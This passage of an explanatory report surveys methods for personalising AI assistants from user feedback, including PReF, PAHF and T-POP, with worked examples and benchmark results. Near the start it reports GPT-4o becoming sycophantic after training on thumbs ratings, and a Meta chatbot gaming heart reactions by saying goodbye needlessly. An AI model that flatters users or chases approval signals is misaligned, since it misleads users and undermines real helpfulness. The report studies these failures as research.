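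Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests also used thumbs ratings as one measure, so they relied partly on the same kind of approval as the training and were poorly suited to detecting that this approval was misleading.

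By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### How much to blame on the thumbs

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer, more cautious account, it said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It added that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The evidence supports the claim that the thumbs signal was one of several changes and probably contributed, but doesn't show that it would have caused the problem alone or how large its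 share was. To find that out, OpenAI would have to compare the released model with one trained identically except for the thumbs signal, and it has published no such comparison.

Meta has run a similar experiment with heart reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users. The version with the highest weight received 28 per cent more hearts than the version with zero weight. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It also said goodbye needlessly, sometimes in several replies in a row, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from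 0.72 to 2.8 per cent.

The share of messages that received a heart rose only from about 0.1 to 0.128 per cent. Per million messages, there were about 280 more hearts and about 21,000 more responses containing "bye". Across ten earlier models, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts from live users, so it predicted hearts well, but hearts were a poor measure of a good answer. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, but they did show that rewarding a model for approval can change its manner and make it less helpful.

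### Delay and quantity

Cursor retrains its models quickly, but each cycle needs a great deal of feedback. Tab receives some 25 to 33 million requests in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, though Cursor doesn't say how many it trains on. Composer's cycle uses billions of tokens. Meta's predictor learnt from 100,000 hearts, which implies about 100 million messages at a rate of one heart per thousand. OpenAI also used live feedback, but had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

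An update needs as much feedback in a short cycle as in a long one. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of reactions, so a cycle a quarter as long has twice the error because it collects a quarter of the feedback. Jackson and colleagues say that live rewards are noisy even with on-policy data, and that progress requires large batches.

Cursor's gains are so small that detecting them takes feedback from many users. If 10 per cent of follow-ups expressed dissatisfaction, distinguishing a 3.13 per cent reduction from chance at the usual 95 per cent level would take about 70,000 follow-ups for each version. Someone who sent 50 a day would need almost four years to supply enough for one version. Personal preferences can be much stronger than this average effect and so need less evidence, but a system can't find them by running Cursor's procedure on one user's data.

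The delay may also grow as agents take on longer tasks. Users now usually react within an hour of an edit, but they may come to return only every few hours to judge the finished work. Cursor expects this feedback to be less frequent but clearer. It will also cover more decisions, which makes it harder to tell which ones caused the user's reaction.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a partial remedy. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates the model's token probabilities with the hint in context. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. Cursor used the method on coding style and communication as well as tool errors. This assigns credit much more precisely, but all users still share the same weights.

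### Tailoring a model to one organisation

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues wrote that Cursor was exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organisations or types of work. Training on the reactions of one company's programmers would suit this, since they often share conventions that outsiders don't. Cursor doesn't appear to have announced such a model since. Its account of Composer 2.5 describes one model for all customers and plans for a larger one with SpaceXAI. In August Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it, and presented Grok 4.6 as an early result of their joint work. By the end of November the editor had become Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

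The tailoring that Cursor has released does not change the model. In October, Lalkaka's *Introducing the Agent SDK* presented a toolkit that lets a software team define its own agents in code and connect them to the places where it works. The team can read and change these definitions itself, without waiting for a retrained model.

If Cursor trained separate weights for each organisation, it would have little data for each one. A company that accounts for one thousandth of Composer's use would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months, to produce as much feedback as the shared loop collects in five hours. It might need less feedback if its habits were very different from the average. Privacy settings could reduce the supply further. Cursor has enforced a privacy mode by default for business customers, under which it retains none of their code, so the customers most likely to want their own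 model may supply the least data for training it.

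## Shared reward features with weights for each user: PReF

A single user supplies far too little feedback for a training procedure like Cursor's. PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization) therefore learns from many people what users tend to disagree about, such as length or formality, and then needs to learn only each new user's preferences on those points. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that this takes 10 to 20 answers from the user.

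As in the design that Park and colleagues analysed, everyone shares a set of features and each user has only a weight for each one. A network φ computes J features for a response, and the user's reward is their sum, weighted by the user's list λ:

r(x, y) = λ · φ(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y the response. If the first feature measures brevity, Mara's first weight is positive and Tom's is negative. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores becomes λ · d:

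P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ · d), where d = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)

### Learning the features from many people

Training starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. Nobody has to name the features in advance, but the data must record who made each judgement, and several people must have judged the same pairs.

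Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds a few patterns that can be combined in different proportions to reproduce most of the table. This gives initial weights for each person and initial features for each pair of responses. PReF trains a language model with an extra output layer to predict these features from the text, so PReF can also score responses nobody has judged. It then adjusts the model and each person's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

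The second stage is unstable on its own because its predictions depend on the product of the weights and features. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, so both can drift to extreme values. PReF therefore penalises large weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed either the penalty or the SVD start, results varied more from one training run to the next.

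The paper also used GPT-4 to describe the main directions in the learned features by comparing the responses at either end of each. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits built into the data.

### Estimating one user's weights

For a new user, PReF freezes φ and fits only λ. This is logistic regression, which has a single best solution, and fitting six or eight weights takes almost no time.

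The following update is a simplified version with two features, brevity and formality. Mara is new, so her weights start at (0, 0) and the system gives every comparison even odds. She picks a summary that exceeds the other by 1 in brevity and falls short of it by 0.5 in formality, so d = (1, −0.5). One gradient step of size 1 adds the prediction error times d:

λ_new = λ + (1 − σ(λ · d)) · d = (0, 0) + 0.5 · (1, −0.5) = (0.5, −0.25)

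Suppose the next pair differs by (0.8, 0.4), so the first summary is briefer and more formal. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.57, so the system now predicts a 57 per cent chance that Mara will choose the first summary.

After her single answer, her estimated weight for formality is also slightly negative, though she may not dislike formality. The summary she chose happened to be less formal, and one comparison can't show which difference mattered to her.

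PReF refits λ to all of the user's answers after each new one, instead of taking a single step. It again penalises large weights, because otherwise the best fit to one answer would be an infinitely strong preference. Old and new answers count equally, so the method has no special way of handling preference drift.

### Choosing informative questions

PReF asks about the pair whose outcome depends most on what it doesn't yet know about the user. It measures this uncertainty, up to a constant factor, as

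u(d) = √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = cI + Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p is the predicted probability for each one, I is the identity matrix and c is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Each answer makes H larger in the direction of the pair that the user judged, so uncertainty falls for similar pairs and stays high for pairs that differ in other ways.

After Mara's first answer, the most uncertain direction is (0.5, 1), at right angles to (1, −0.5), so PReF would show her a brief, very formal summary beside a longer, casual one. With her current weights, the sum for this pair is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 0, so the odds are even. If she picks the formal one, the simplified update moves her weights to (0.75, 0.25), and her apparent dislike of formality disappears. If she picks the casual one, her weights become (0.25, −0.75), which would mean tone matters more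 to her than length.

In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random. Comparing two full answers takes effort, and few people will do it 40 times before an assistant becomes useful.

### Steering the output without retraining

PReF adjusts the output while the language model is running and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The simplest way to do this is best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N candidate answers and the user sees the one with the highest score, λ · φ. Suppose one candidate has features (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.2, 0.9). With weights of (0.75, 0.25), Mara's scores are 0.70 and 0.375, so she gets the first. If Tom's weights are (−0.5, 0.5), his scores are −0.40 and 0.35, so he gets the second.

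Best-of-N works even when the developer has no access to the model's weights, but generating many candidate responses takes time and money. PReF can also shift token probabilities towards a higher expected reward as the model writes. With either method, λ belongs to the external layer, and updating it for one user doesn't change anyone else's answers. PReF still assigns credit to whole responses, as RLHF does.

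### Results with simulated users

The first test used the Attributes dataset, in which GPT-4o simulated 84 users. Each user had two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise and humorous or serious. All of them judged the same 100 pairs of answers. The second test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations and survey answers from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. PRISM's participants rarely judged the same responses, so GPT-4o simulated them too, using their survey profiles, and produced about 110,000 judgements. The users in the final tests were new to the system.

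With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF predicted preferences 10 to 15 per cent better than a single reward model, on a measure of ranking accuracy. Five answers were enough for PReF to overtake that model. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the steered answer to an unsteered one. PReF's advantage in win rate was about 10 per cent on PRISM and over 25 per cent on Attributes.

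PRISM's participants had also written instructions telling a language model how to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9 per cent of the time, while PReF reached 76.7 per cent after five answers from the user and 80.2 per cent after ten. That suggests people's choices can reveal more than their own descriptions of what they want. But PReF had learnt its features from simulated judgements much like those used to score it, which gave it an advantage over the written instructions.

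### The human study

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's default. The volunteers didn't know about this split. The features came from Attributes, so no human judgements had shaped them.

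The personalised answers won 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57.4 to 76.6. Among the 25 participants in the breakdown by person, some preferred the personalised answer almost every time and others were nearly indifferent, perhaps because the seven attributes didn't include anything they cared about.

This evidence comes from real people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the study compared PReF only with GPT-4o's default answer. To make the personalised answer, GPT-4o revised its default answer to fit many random combinations of traits, and PReF picked the revision that best fitted the volunteer. If nearly all the volunteers liked confident, concise prose, a single reward model choosing from the same revisions might have won just as often.

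### A reward model trained on one user alone

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each user on that user's answers alone. These models performed poorly with the 5 to 40 answers that a new user might reasonably give, and needed more than 500 comparisons to reach their full accuracy. PReF reached that accuracy with about one twenty-fifth of the data. At five comparisons a day, 500 would take Mara more than three months, and her preferences might change in the meantime.

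A model trained only on ten of Mara's answers did worse than PReF, which also learns from other people's judgements. This suggests that adapting to one user depends on pooled data to establish which differences between responses are worth learning about.

The pooled data must also record who made each judgement. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google DeepMind describes nearly the same design under the name reward-feature models. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary reward model without the judges' identities and refitted only its last layer to each new user. With ten answers from the user, this model did no better than the unadapted one, while features learnt with the judges' identities predicted about 70 per cent of choices correctly. About 30 answers were enough to adapt well. The users were synthetic,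 each with a fixed like or dislike for each of 13 computable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs.

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. For m raters who give n answers each, the main term is proportional to

√((W/n + B)/m)

where W is the variation in error within one person's judgements and B is the variation between people. More answers per rater reduce only the W part, so with a fixed number of raters some error remains however much each one answers. Suppose W and B are equal and the developer can afford 10,000 judgements. Taking one from each of 10,000 people makes this term about seven times smaller than taking 100 from each of 100 people. The bound doesn't guarantee useful features, though. Halpern and colleagues' point that one comparison per person isn't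 enough still applies, and PReF also needs people to judge the same pairs, so a developer would want at least a few answers from everyone.

### When the pooled model wins

PReF did less well in an independent test by Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025). *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* compared several personalised reward models on PRISM, with about 14.5 comparisons for each new user. PReF ranked 74.3 per cent of pairs correctly, against 77.9 per cent for a pooled reward model. The margins of error overlap, but none of the personalised methods beat the pooled one. Small separate networks for each user ranked 52.8 per cent correctly, barely above chance, which agrees with the PReF paper's own result for individual models. PReF probably did worse because PRISM's original judgements lack overlap, a gap that Shenfeld and colleagues had used GPT-4o to fill.

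A reward model's accuracy at ranking answers also turned out to be a poor predictor of how well it steers a language model's writing. Rezk and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, where users favoured one of two styles. They used each reward model to steer a language model token by token, then measured how often the combined system favoured the summary that the user had preferred. With PReF it did so 47 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 62 to 65 per cent for the unsteered model. Another system with shared features and individual weights reached 81 per cent, so the design can work. PReF's own experiments with GPT models used the reward model to choose among complete answers, which avoids scoring unfinished text.

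In one test, language models wrote titles in the style of particular researchers, and these were compared with the researchers' real titles. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, putting examples of the user's past choices into the prompt beat every method that steered with a reward model. But Barreto and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance for synthetic users, even with ten examples in the prompt. A likely explanation is that a language model can recognise a researcher's style from a few titles but not an arbitrary taste for adverbs.

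### A distribution, a summary or a network

Variational preference learning (VPL), an earlier method from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, doesn't fit weights to a new user at all. An encoder network reads the user's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a hidden vector z, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Training maximises

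E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | past comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term favours vectors that predict the user's choices. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a common starting distribution p. A wide distribution means VPL is still unsure about the user, and it can use this uncertainty to choose its questions, much as PReF does. On Attributes, VPL scored 78 per cent after five answers and PReF scored 77. After 20 answers, PReF had risen to 85 per cent, while VPL had levelled off at 80.

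PLUS replaces the vector with a short text. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to summarise a user's past conversations and a reward model to predict the user's choices with the help of that summary. The summarising model gets a high reward when its summary improves the predictions, and training alternates between the two models. In a test with two groups of simulated users, who valued either helpfulness or honesty, PLUS predicted 69.4 per cent of choices correctly, against 58.4 per cent for VPL and 58.1 per cent for a pooled model. With summaries from GPT-4o, which had no such training, accuracy was only 59.3 per cent, even with a larger reward model.

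The gain was much smaller on PRISM's real judgements. PLUS reached 62.9 per cent on new conversations with people in the training data, compared with 59.8 per cent for the pooled model. All the personalised methods did poorly for people outside the training data. A user can read a PLUS summary, and software could let them correct it, which is hardly possible with λ or z.

T-POP uses no other users' judgements. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, start each user with an untrained reward network, which reads a numerical representation of the text from an existing model. For each request the language model writes two answers side by side. At every step, the first answer takes the token v with the highest value of

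π(v | text so far) + ω · r(text so far + v)

where π is the language model's probability, r is the user's reward network and ω sets the strength of the steering. The second answer adds a bonus for tokens about which the reward network is uncertain. The user picks one of the two answers, and T-POP retrains the network on all the choices so far.

GPT-4o played users who each wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. In one test of concise answers, a separate scoring model rated the unsteered output at 0.39. T-POP reached 0.56 after five choices and 0.63 after ten, and in similar tests performance peaked after 40 to 60 choices. Flipping 30 per cent of the choices at random lowered the final score only from 0.656 to 0.649. AMULET, a steering method that collects no choices from the user, scored 0.67 in the same test. On average across three language models, however, T-POP did better.

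This is consistent with the 500 comparisons that PReF's individual models needed, because T-POP's main tests gave each user one strong, simple preference and the system generated pairs that would be informative about it. The amount of data an individual model needs therefore depends heavily on how complicated the person's taste is.

T-POP learns from few choices, but a request took about 23 seconds, roughly twice as long as with AMULET. T-POP retrains its reward network in the background, so a choice may not affect the next answer.

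### Tastes outside the learned features

Like Park and colleagues' analysis, PReF assumes that a new user's taste is a mixture of what it has already learnt. Suppose the only features are brevity and formality, but Tom wants a source for every figure. Two equally brief and formal summaries have the same features even if only one cites sources. Their difference d is (0, 0), so the predicted probability that Tom prefers the one with sources is 50 per cent for any λ, however many questions he answers.

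The error can also be harder to notice. If the summaries with sources tend to be longer, Tom's choices will train the system to favour length. It may then choose, with some confidence, a padded page with no sources.

PReF's simulated tests on Attributes couldn't reveal this problem, because the new users combined the same 14 traits as the old ones. Nam and colleagues tested for it in other methods by training reward models on users who preferred to talk about cats or dogs, then testing them on users who preferred birds or rabbits. VPL's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 44.8, which is no better than guessing, while PLUS still reached 93.7. PLUS's summaries can contain the word "rabbits" even if no earlier user mentioned them, and the language model behind its reward model has already learned the word. They didn't test PReF, but its fixed features leave it open to the same failure. PLUS's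 poor results for new PRISM users show that text summaries don't solve the problem for more complicated tastes.

Barreto and colleagues ran a more realistic check, using eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of real people. They trained on all but one and adapted to the one left out with 50 answers. In most cases their method matched or beat a single reward model. So preferences learnt from some groups carry over to others, at least when all reflect broadly shared opinions.

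Adding features widens the range of tastes that PReF can represent, but each adds a weight to estimate from the same few answers. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, going beyond six features brought little improvement. Systems that choose from a fixed list are also limited in the tastes they can represent. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026), for example, uses pairwise choices to find the best of a set of ready-made user descriptions, and can't return one outside it.

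A developer could check for this problem by predicting each of Tom's answers before adding it to the data. If the predictions on randomly chosen pairs are still near chance after 20 answers, the features probably miss what he cares about. More comparisons would not fix that, but letting him type a request such as "cite your sources" might.

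## Written preference notes updated by correction: PAHF

A written note can hold anything a user can put into words, including Tom's wish for sources, which PReF's fixed features may miss. Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), a design from Meta, Princeton and Duke, keeps short notes about each user and rewrites them when the user corrects the agent. The language model's weights stay fixed, and one user's notes don't affect other users. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* and test it only with simulated users.

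### A question before acting, a correction afterwards

When a request arrives, PAHF searches the user's notes. An embedding model turns the request and the scene (such as the drinks on a counter) into a list of numbers, and PAHF retrieves the few notes whose lists are closest. This measure of closeness is fixed, whereas some other systems learn which notes to select for a user. The language model then summarises what is relevant to the request in the retrieved notes.

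Next, the agent decides whether the request is ambiguous. If the right choice depends on a preference that isn't in the notes, its prompt tells it to ask the user. "Bring me my favourite drink" is therefore ambiguous for a new user and clear for someone whose notes name a drink. PAHF stores the answer before the agent acts, so the agent shouldn't need to ask the same question again.

After the agent acts, a user who sees that the result is wrong can say what they wanted instead, and PAHF updates the notes before the next request. The agent therefore uses questions to fill gaps in its notes and corrections to fix errors in them. A correction is also more specific than a score for a whole response, because the user identifies which decision was wrong and what would have been better.

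### From a correction to a note

Answers and corrections go through the same three steps. First, a language model decides whether the feedback contains any personal information, and PAHF discards feedback that doesn't, such as "thank you". Second, the model summarises the remaining feedback as a short note. Third, PAHF finds the existing note most similar to the new one. If the similarity is above a threshold τ, the model combines the two notes, and the combined note replaces the existing one. Otherwise, PAHF adds the new note.

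The summarising step determines how widely a correction applies. When Mara says "too long" in a hurry, the resulting note may cover all her summaries, even if she meant only the ones she reads before meetings.

The threshold τ matters because similarity mostly reflects whether two notes share a topic and is a poor guide to whether they agree. "Mara likes short summaries" and "Mara likes long summaries" are similar, so PAHF will probably merge them, which is right if she has changed her mind. "Short summaries before meetings" and "long summaries of contracts" are also similar, but merging them works only if the merged note keeps both conditions. If τ is too high, contradictory notes both stay in the store, and a search may return either.

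PAHF prompts the model to check for real changes of mind by looking for phrases such as "used to like", and to treat a conditional preference, such as a drink for when the user is tired, as an addition. But when merging old and new information, it prompts the model only to write one coherent summary, and relies on the model to leave out what is no longer true.

### Avery's favourite drink

In the paper's worked example, a simulated user called Avery asks a robot for a favourite drink. The robot has herbal tea, coffee, iced tea and rice cakes in front of it. PAHF finds no relevant note, so the robot asks which drink is the favourite, and Avery chooses herbal tea. On a later request, the summary of Avery's notes lists herbal tea as the favourite morning drink, and the robot brings it without asking.

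Avery then starts to prefer coffee. The robot retrieves the same information and brings tea. Avery explains that the preference has changed and asks for coffee, and PAHF rewrites the note. The next summary lists coffee as the favourite, so the robot brings coffee after one mistake and one correction.

The summary no longer includes the word "morning", although Avery said nothing about the time of day. A rewrite can widen a note's scope like this without the user noticing.

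The new note also replaces the old one outright. *HabitusMem* (2026) argues for keeping a withdrawn preference and marking it as withdrawn. In one of its cases, an agent had to choose between answers that differed only in whether they relied on a preference the user had dropped. The preference appeared in three different wordings, and the marked record let the agent recognise all of them. An agent that had deleted the preference would have had nothing to compare them with. But keeping old information is also risky, because the agent may still use it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that correctly found material on Indian classical music for a user with a new interest in it, but still linked the answer to the user's old interest in Pacific Island rhythms.

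### Three results about mistakes

Liang and colleagues also analyse how many mistakes to expect from such an agent. Suppose a user makes T requests and changes preference at most K times. A share γ of the requests is ambiguous, meaning that even the agent's best guess from what it knows has at least a fixed chance of being wrong. On each ambiguous request, the agent may ask k questions, each with m possible answers.

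The first result is that an agent needs corrections when preferences change. If no request looks ambiguous, an agent that never learns from corrections makes Ω(T) expected mistakes, which means the number grows at least in proportion to the number of requests, T. An agent that repairs its notes after the first mistake following each change makes only O(K) mistakes, at most a constant multiple of the number of changes, K.

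In the proof, the user's preference changes once, at a random moment, and nothing in the requests reveals the change. At request t, the old choice is wrong with probability t/T and the new one with probability 1 − t/T. Even an agent that always picks the choice less likely to be wrong makes about T/4 mistakes, or 250 in 1,000 requests.

This argument depends on the agent never asking. An agent designed to allow for changing preferences would rely less on a note as it aged, and could ask whether Avery still likes tea. Asking on every twentieth request would take 50 questions in 1,000 requests and limit the agent to 19 mistakes per change. Corrections take much less effort from the user, but they aren't the only way to discover a change.

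The second result is that an agent needs to ask questions when requests are ambiguous. With stable preferences, an agent that never asks makes Ω(γT) mistakes, while one that asks k good questions each time makes O(γT · m^(−k)). A question is good if it divides the chance of a wrong choice by at least m, whatever the answer.

The third result combines the other two. An agent that asks on ambiguous requests and repairs its notes after the first mistake following each change has an expected number of mistakes of

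O(K + γT · m^(−k))

With T = 1,000, γ = 0.2, m = 4, k = 2 and K = 3, the expression in brackets is 3 + 200/16 = 15.5. It would be 53 with one question per ambiguous request and 203 with no questions. The O notation ignores constant factors, so these figures show how the terms compare but don't predict how many mistakes a real agent would make.

The bound includes mistakes but not questions. Asking twice on each of the 200 ambiguous requests takes 400 questions. The second 200 reduce the total by only 37.5 mistakes, which is more than five questions for each mistake avoided. Many people would rather send back a wrong drink than answer that many extra questions.

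### Accurate feedback

The analysis assumes that users answer truthfully and that a correction always identifies the right action. Occasional wrong answers can undo much of the benefit. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer always leads to a wrong action, about 20 of the 200 ambiguous requests fail for that reason alone, more than the 12.5 failures the formula allows across all 200. PAHF would also save the wrong answers as notes, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it has no method for handling mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

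Real users often give vague feedback, or none at all. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about their use of chatbots. When an answer was wrong, many repeated or rephrased the request, restarted the conversation, or fixed the work themselves. Those who did comment often wrote things like "Improve the flow", with little detail about what to change. Sharma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, only 3.89 per cent of which contained feedback. In PAHF, a wrong note stays in place if the user doesn't correct the mistake. If Avery corrected one mistake in four at random, the robot would make four mistakes on average after each change.

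Users also can't correct mistakes they can't see. Avery can tell tea from coffee, but someone who asks an agent to change a booking may not know whether it worked. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested an agent that trained an adapter on its customers' reactions. The simulated customers couldn't see the outcome, and 80 per cent of what the agent learnt from consisted of failures they had thanked it for.

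### Immediate repair

The bound also assumes that one correction fixes the problem until the next change. This requires the system to store the right note, retrieve it when it is relevant and follow it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested storage and retrieval with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Their benchmark, MemPABench, follows four simulated users through 99 sessions each over an imagined four months. The users have preferences about how an agent should behave, such as whether it should ask before sending a message, and each user changes five of them. Agents with one of three retrieval-based memories chose the right setting both before and after a change in 10.8 to 15.0 per cent of cases. An agent with no memory did so in 11.2 per cent of cases by following its defaults, and one that could read its whole memory file did so in 25.4 per cent. When the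 prompt stated the current preference, the figure was 98.3 per cent.

Retrieval caused much of the trouble. The retrieval-based memories supplied a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases, because searching with the user's message mostly brought back the content of earlier tasks. The memory file contained a relevant preference in 60 of 111 cases, but agents then applied preferences too widely. For example, after a user asked for one task at a time in a personal conversation, agents did the same at work, where the user wanted something else. PAHF's task is easier because its store holds only preference notes and its users state their wishes outright, while the MemPABench users showed theirs only through reactions.

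An agent can also read a note and fail to follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 29 checks drawn from one real user's past corrections to coding agents. The models satisfied 31.6 per cent of the checks with no rules, 42.5 per cent with Mem0, a widely used memory system, and 55.0 per cent with all the rules in the prompt. Giving each rule an explicit scope and checking the agent's work against the rule raised this to 70.1 per cent. The sample is small, but the finding matters for the first result, because if an agent breaks even a correct note on some fixed share of requests, the number of its mistakes keeps growing with T instead of stopping at one per change.

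### The four-phase experiment

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF in two settings. In the first, 40 simulated users asked a robot to fetch or put away household objects. Their preferences depended on circumstances and were often unusual, so the robot couldn't rely on common sense to guess them. One user drank black coffee by default, herbal tea when drowsy and iced water when dehydrated. In the second, 20 simulated users asked an agent to buy a product. The agent could choose one of three products or buy nothing, and a product was acceptable only if every listed feature suited the user. Some products had very attractive features but were wrong because of a single unacceptable one.

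GPT-4o acted as both the agent and the users, except in shopping, where a fixed program gave the corrections. These corrections named the feature at fault. The agent could ask at most one question per task. Each phase had 30 household tasks or 45 shopping tasks per user.

In Phase 1 the agents began with no notes and went through the tasks several times, learning from feedback. Phase 2 tested them on new tasks without feedback. In Phase 3 the users' preferences changed, and the agents repeated the Phase 1 tasks with feedback. Phase 4 tested them again without feedback. Because the agents went through the learning tasks repeatedly, the test scores don't show whether a single correction was enough.

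Of the four agents tested, one had no memory, one could only ask questions beforehand, one could only learn from corrections, and PAHF did both. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Agent | Household, before change (Phase 2) | Household, after change (Phase 4) | Shopping, before change (Phase 2) | Shopping, after change (Phase 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
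| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

The paper's text gives 67.9 and 70.5 per cent as household results from Phase 4, after the change, but its table lists them under Phase 2. The figures here follow the table, which matches the project page, also titled *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. This affects the conclusion, because on the table's figures PAHF's lead over corrections alone in household tasks after the change is 0.5 points, which is within the margins of error, rather than 2.6.

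Corrections therefore account for most of the benefit in the tests. Questions helped more at the start of Phase 1, when agents that could ask made fewer mistakes on their first tasks. Those early mistakes matter because a real user who repeatedly gets the wrong thing may stop using the agent.

### Why asking beforehand isn't enough

In household tasks, after users' preferences changed, the agent that only asked questions scored 35.7 per cent, while the agent with no memory scored 44.8 per cent. Once the first agent had a note saying that Avery liked herbal tea, a request for a favourite drink no longer looked ambiguous, so it didn't ask. It also couldn't use corrections, so it kept bringing tea after Avery's preference had changed.

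The agent without memory improved from 32.3 to 44.8 per cent although it learnt nothing. This is probably because Liang and colleagues created the new household preferences by reversing the old ones, and the reverse of an unusual preference is often a common one. For example, the user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink, which a model might well guess. Outdated notes then did harm because the agent followed them instead of making a reasonable guess.

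The shopping results fit this account less well. The agent that only asked improved from 34.4 to 56.0 per cent after the preferences changed. The other two agents with memory improved even more, so the new preferences may have been easier to learn. The agent that only asked still finished 10.9 points behind the agent that learnt only from corrections.

All four agents used the same fixed model, and none trained any weights on a user's feedback. The experiment is evidence that correctable notes work better than notes an agent can only add to by asking. It can't show that notes work better than an adapter, because that comparison would require giving both the same user history.

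### Inferring preferences from past sessions

Asking questions and taking corrections both demand effort from the user. A web agent could instead adapt while in use by inferring users' preferences from their past behaviour. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 480 tasks on a shopping site, a forum and a map. Ten invented users each had twelve preferences, such as cycling or vegan food. A language model given those preferences produced recordings of the users' past sessions. The agent retrieved two of these sessions, inferred a preference from the screenshots and attempted the task. For example, it might have to say how long a journey takes without being told the means of transport.

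The best agent, based on Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 15.62 per cent of the time, compared with 7.71 per cent for the same model with no history. With the relevant preference written in the prompt, it reached 82.92 per cent. The search found the right session in 71.88 per cent of tasks, so most failures came after the search. The agent's behaviour matched the user's preference in 27.71 per cent of tasks, and it completed fewer than half of those tasks. The recordings contained the information, since two people who viewed a sample of them identified the preference about 86 per cent of the time.

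These results support putting a preference into words, as PAHF does, over leaving the agent to infer it from behaviour. They don't test PAHF's method of doing this, because AdaptArena has no live corrections and its users' preferences never change.

Even when the notes are accurate, the agent must also choose which ones to apply. When Shin and colleagues put all twelve of a user's preferences in the prompt, the Gemini agent's success rate was 68.33 per cent, almost 15 points lower than when they included only the relevant one. In one case, an agent looking for blue cheese correctly applied the user's preference for European cheese, but then sorted the products by an unrelated preference and gave the wrong answer.

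## Small numerical user models around a fixed agent: VARS and FABLE

An agent with accurate notes must still decide whether to read them and which ones matter for a given request. Two systems published in 2026 learn such choices separately for each user and store what they learn as numbers outside the language model. VARS (Vector-Adapted Retrieval Scoring) learns which of a user's notes to put in the prompt. FABLE (Factorized Adaptive Bandit Layer for Execution) learns how to approach a task, such as whether to consult the notes, ask a question first or keep the answer short. Both learn from a single number per interaction and leave the language model's weights fixed. Both were tested with simulated users.

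### A retrieval bonus for each user

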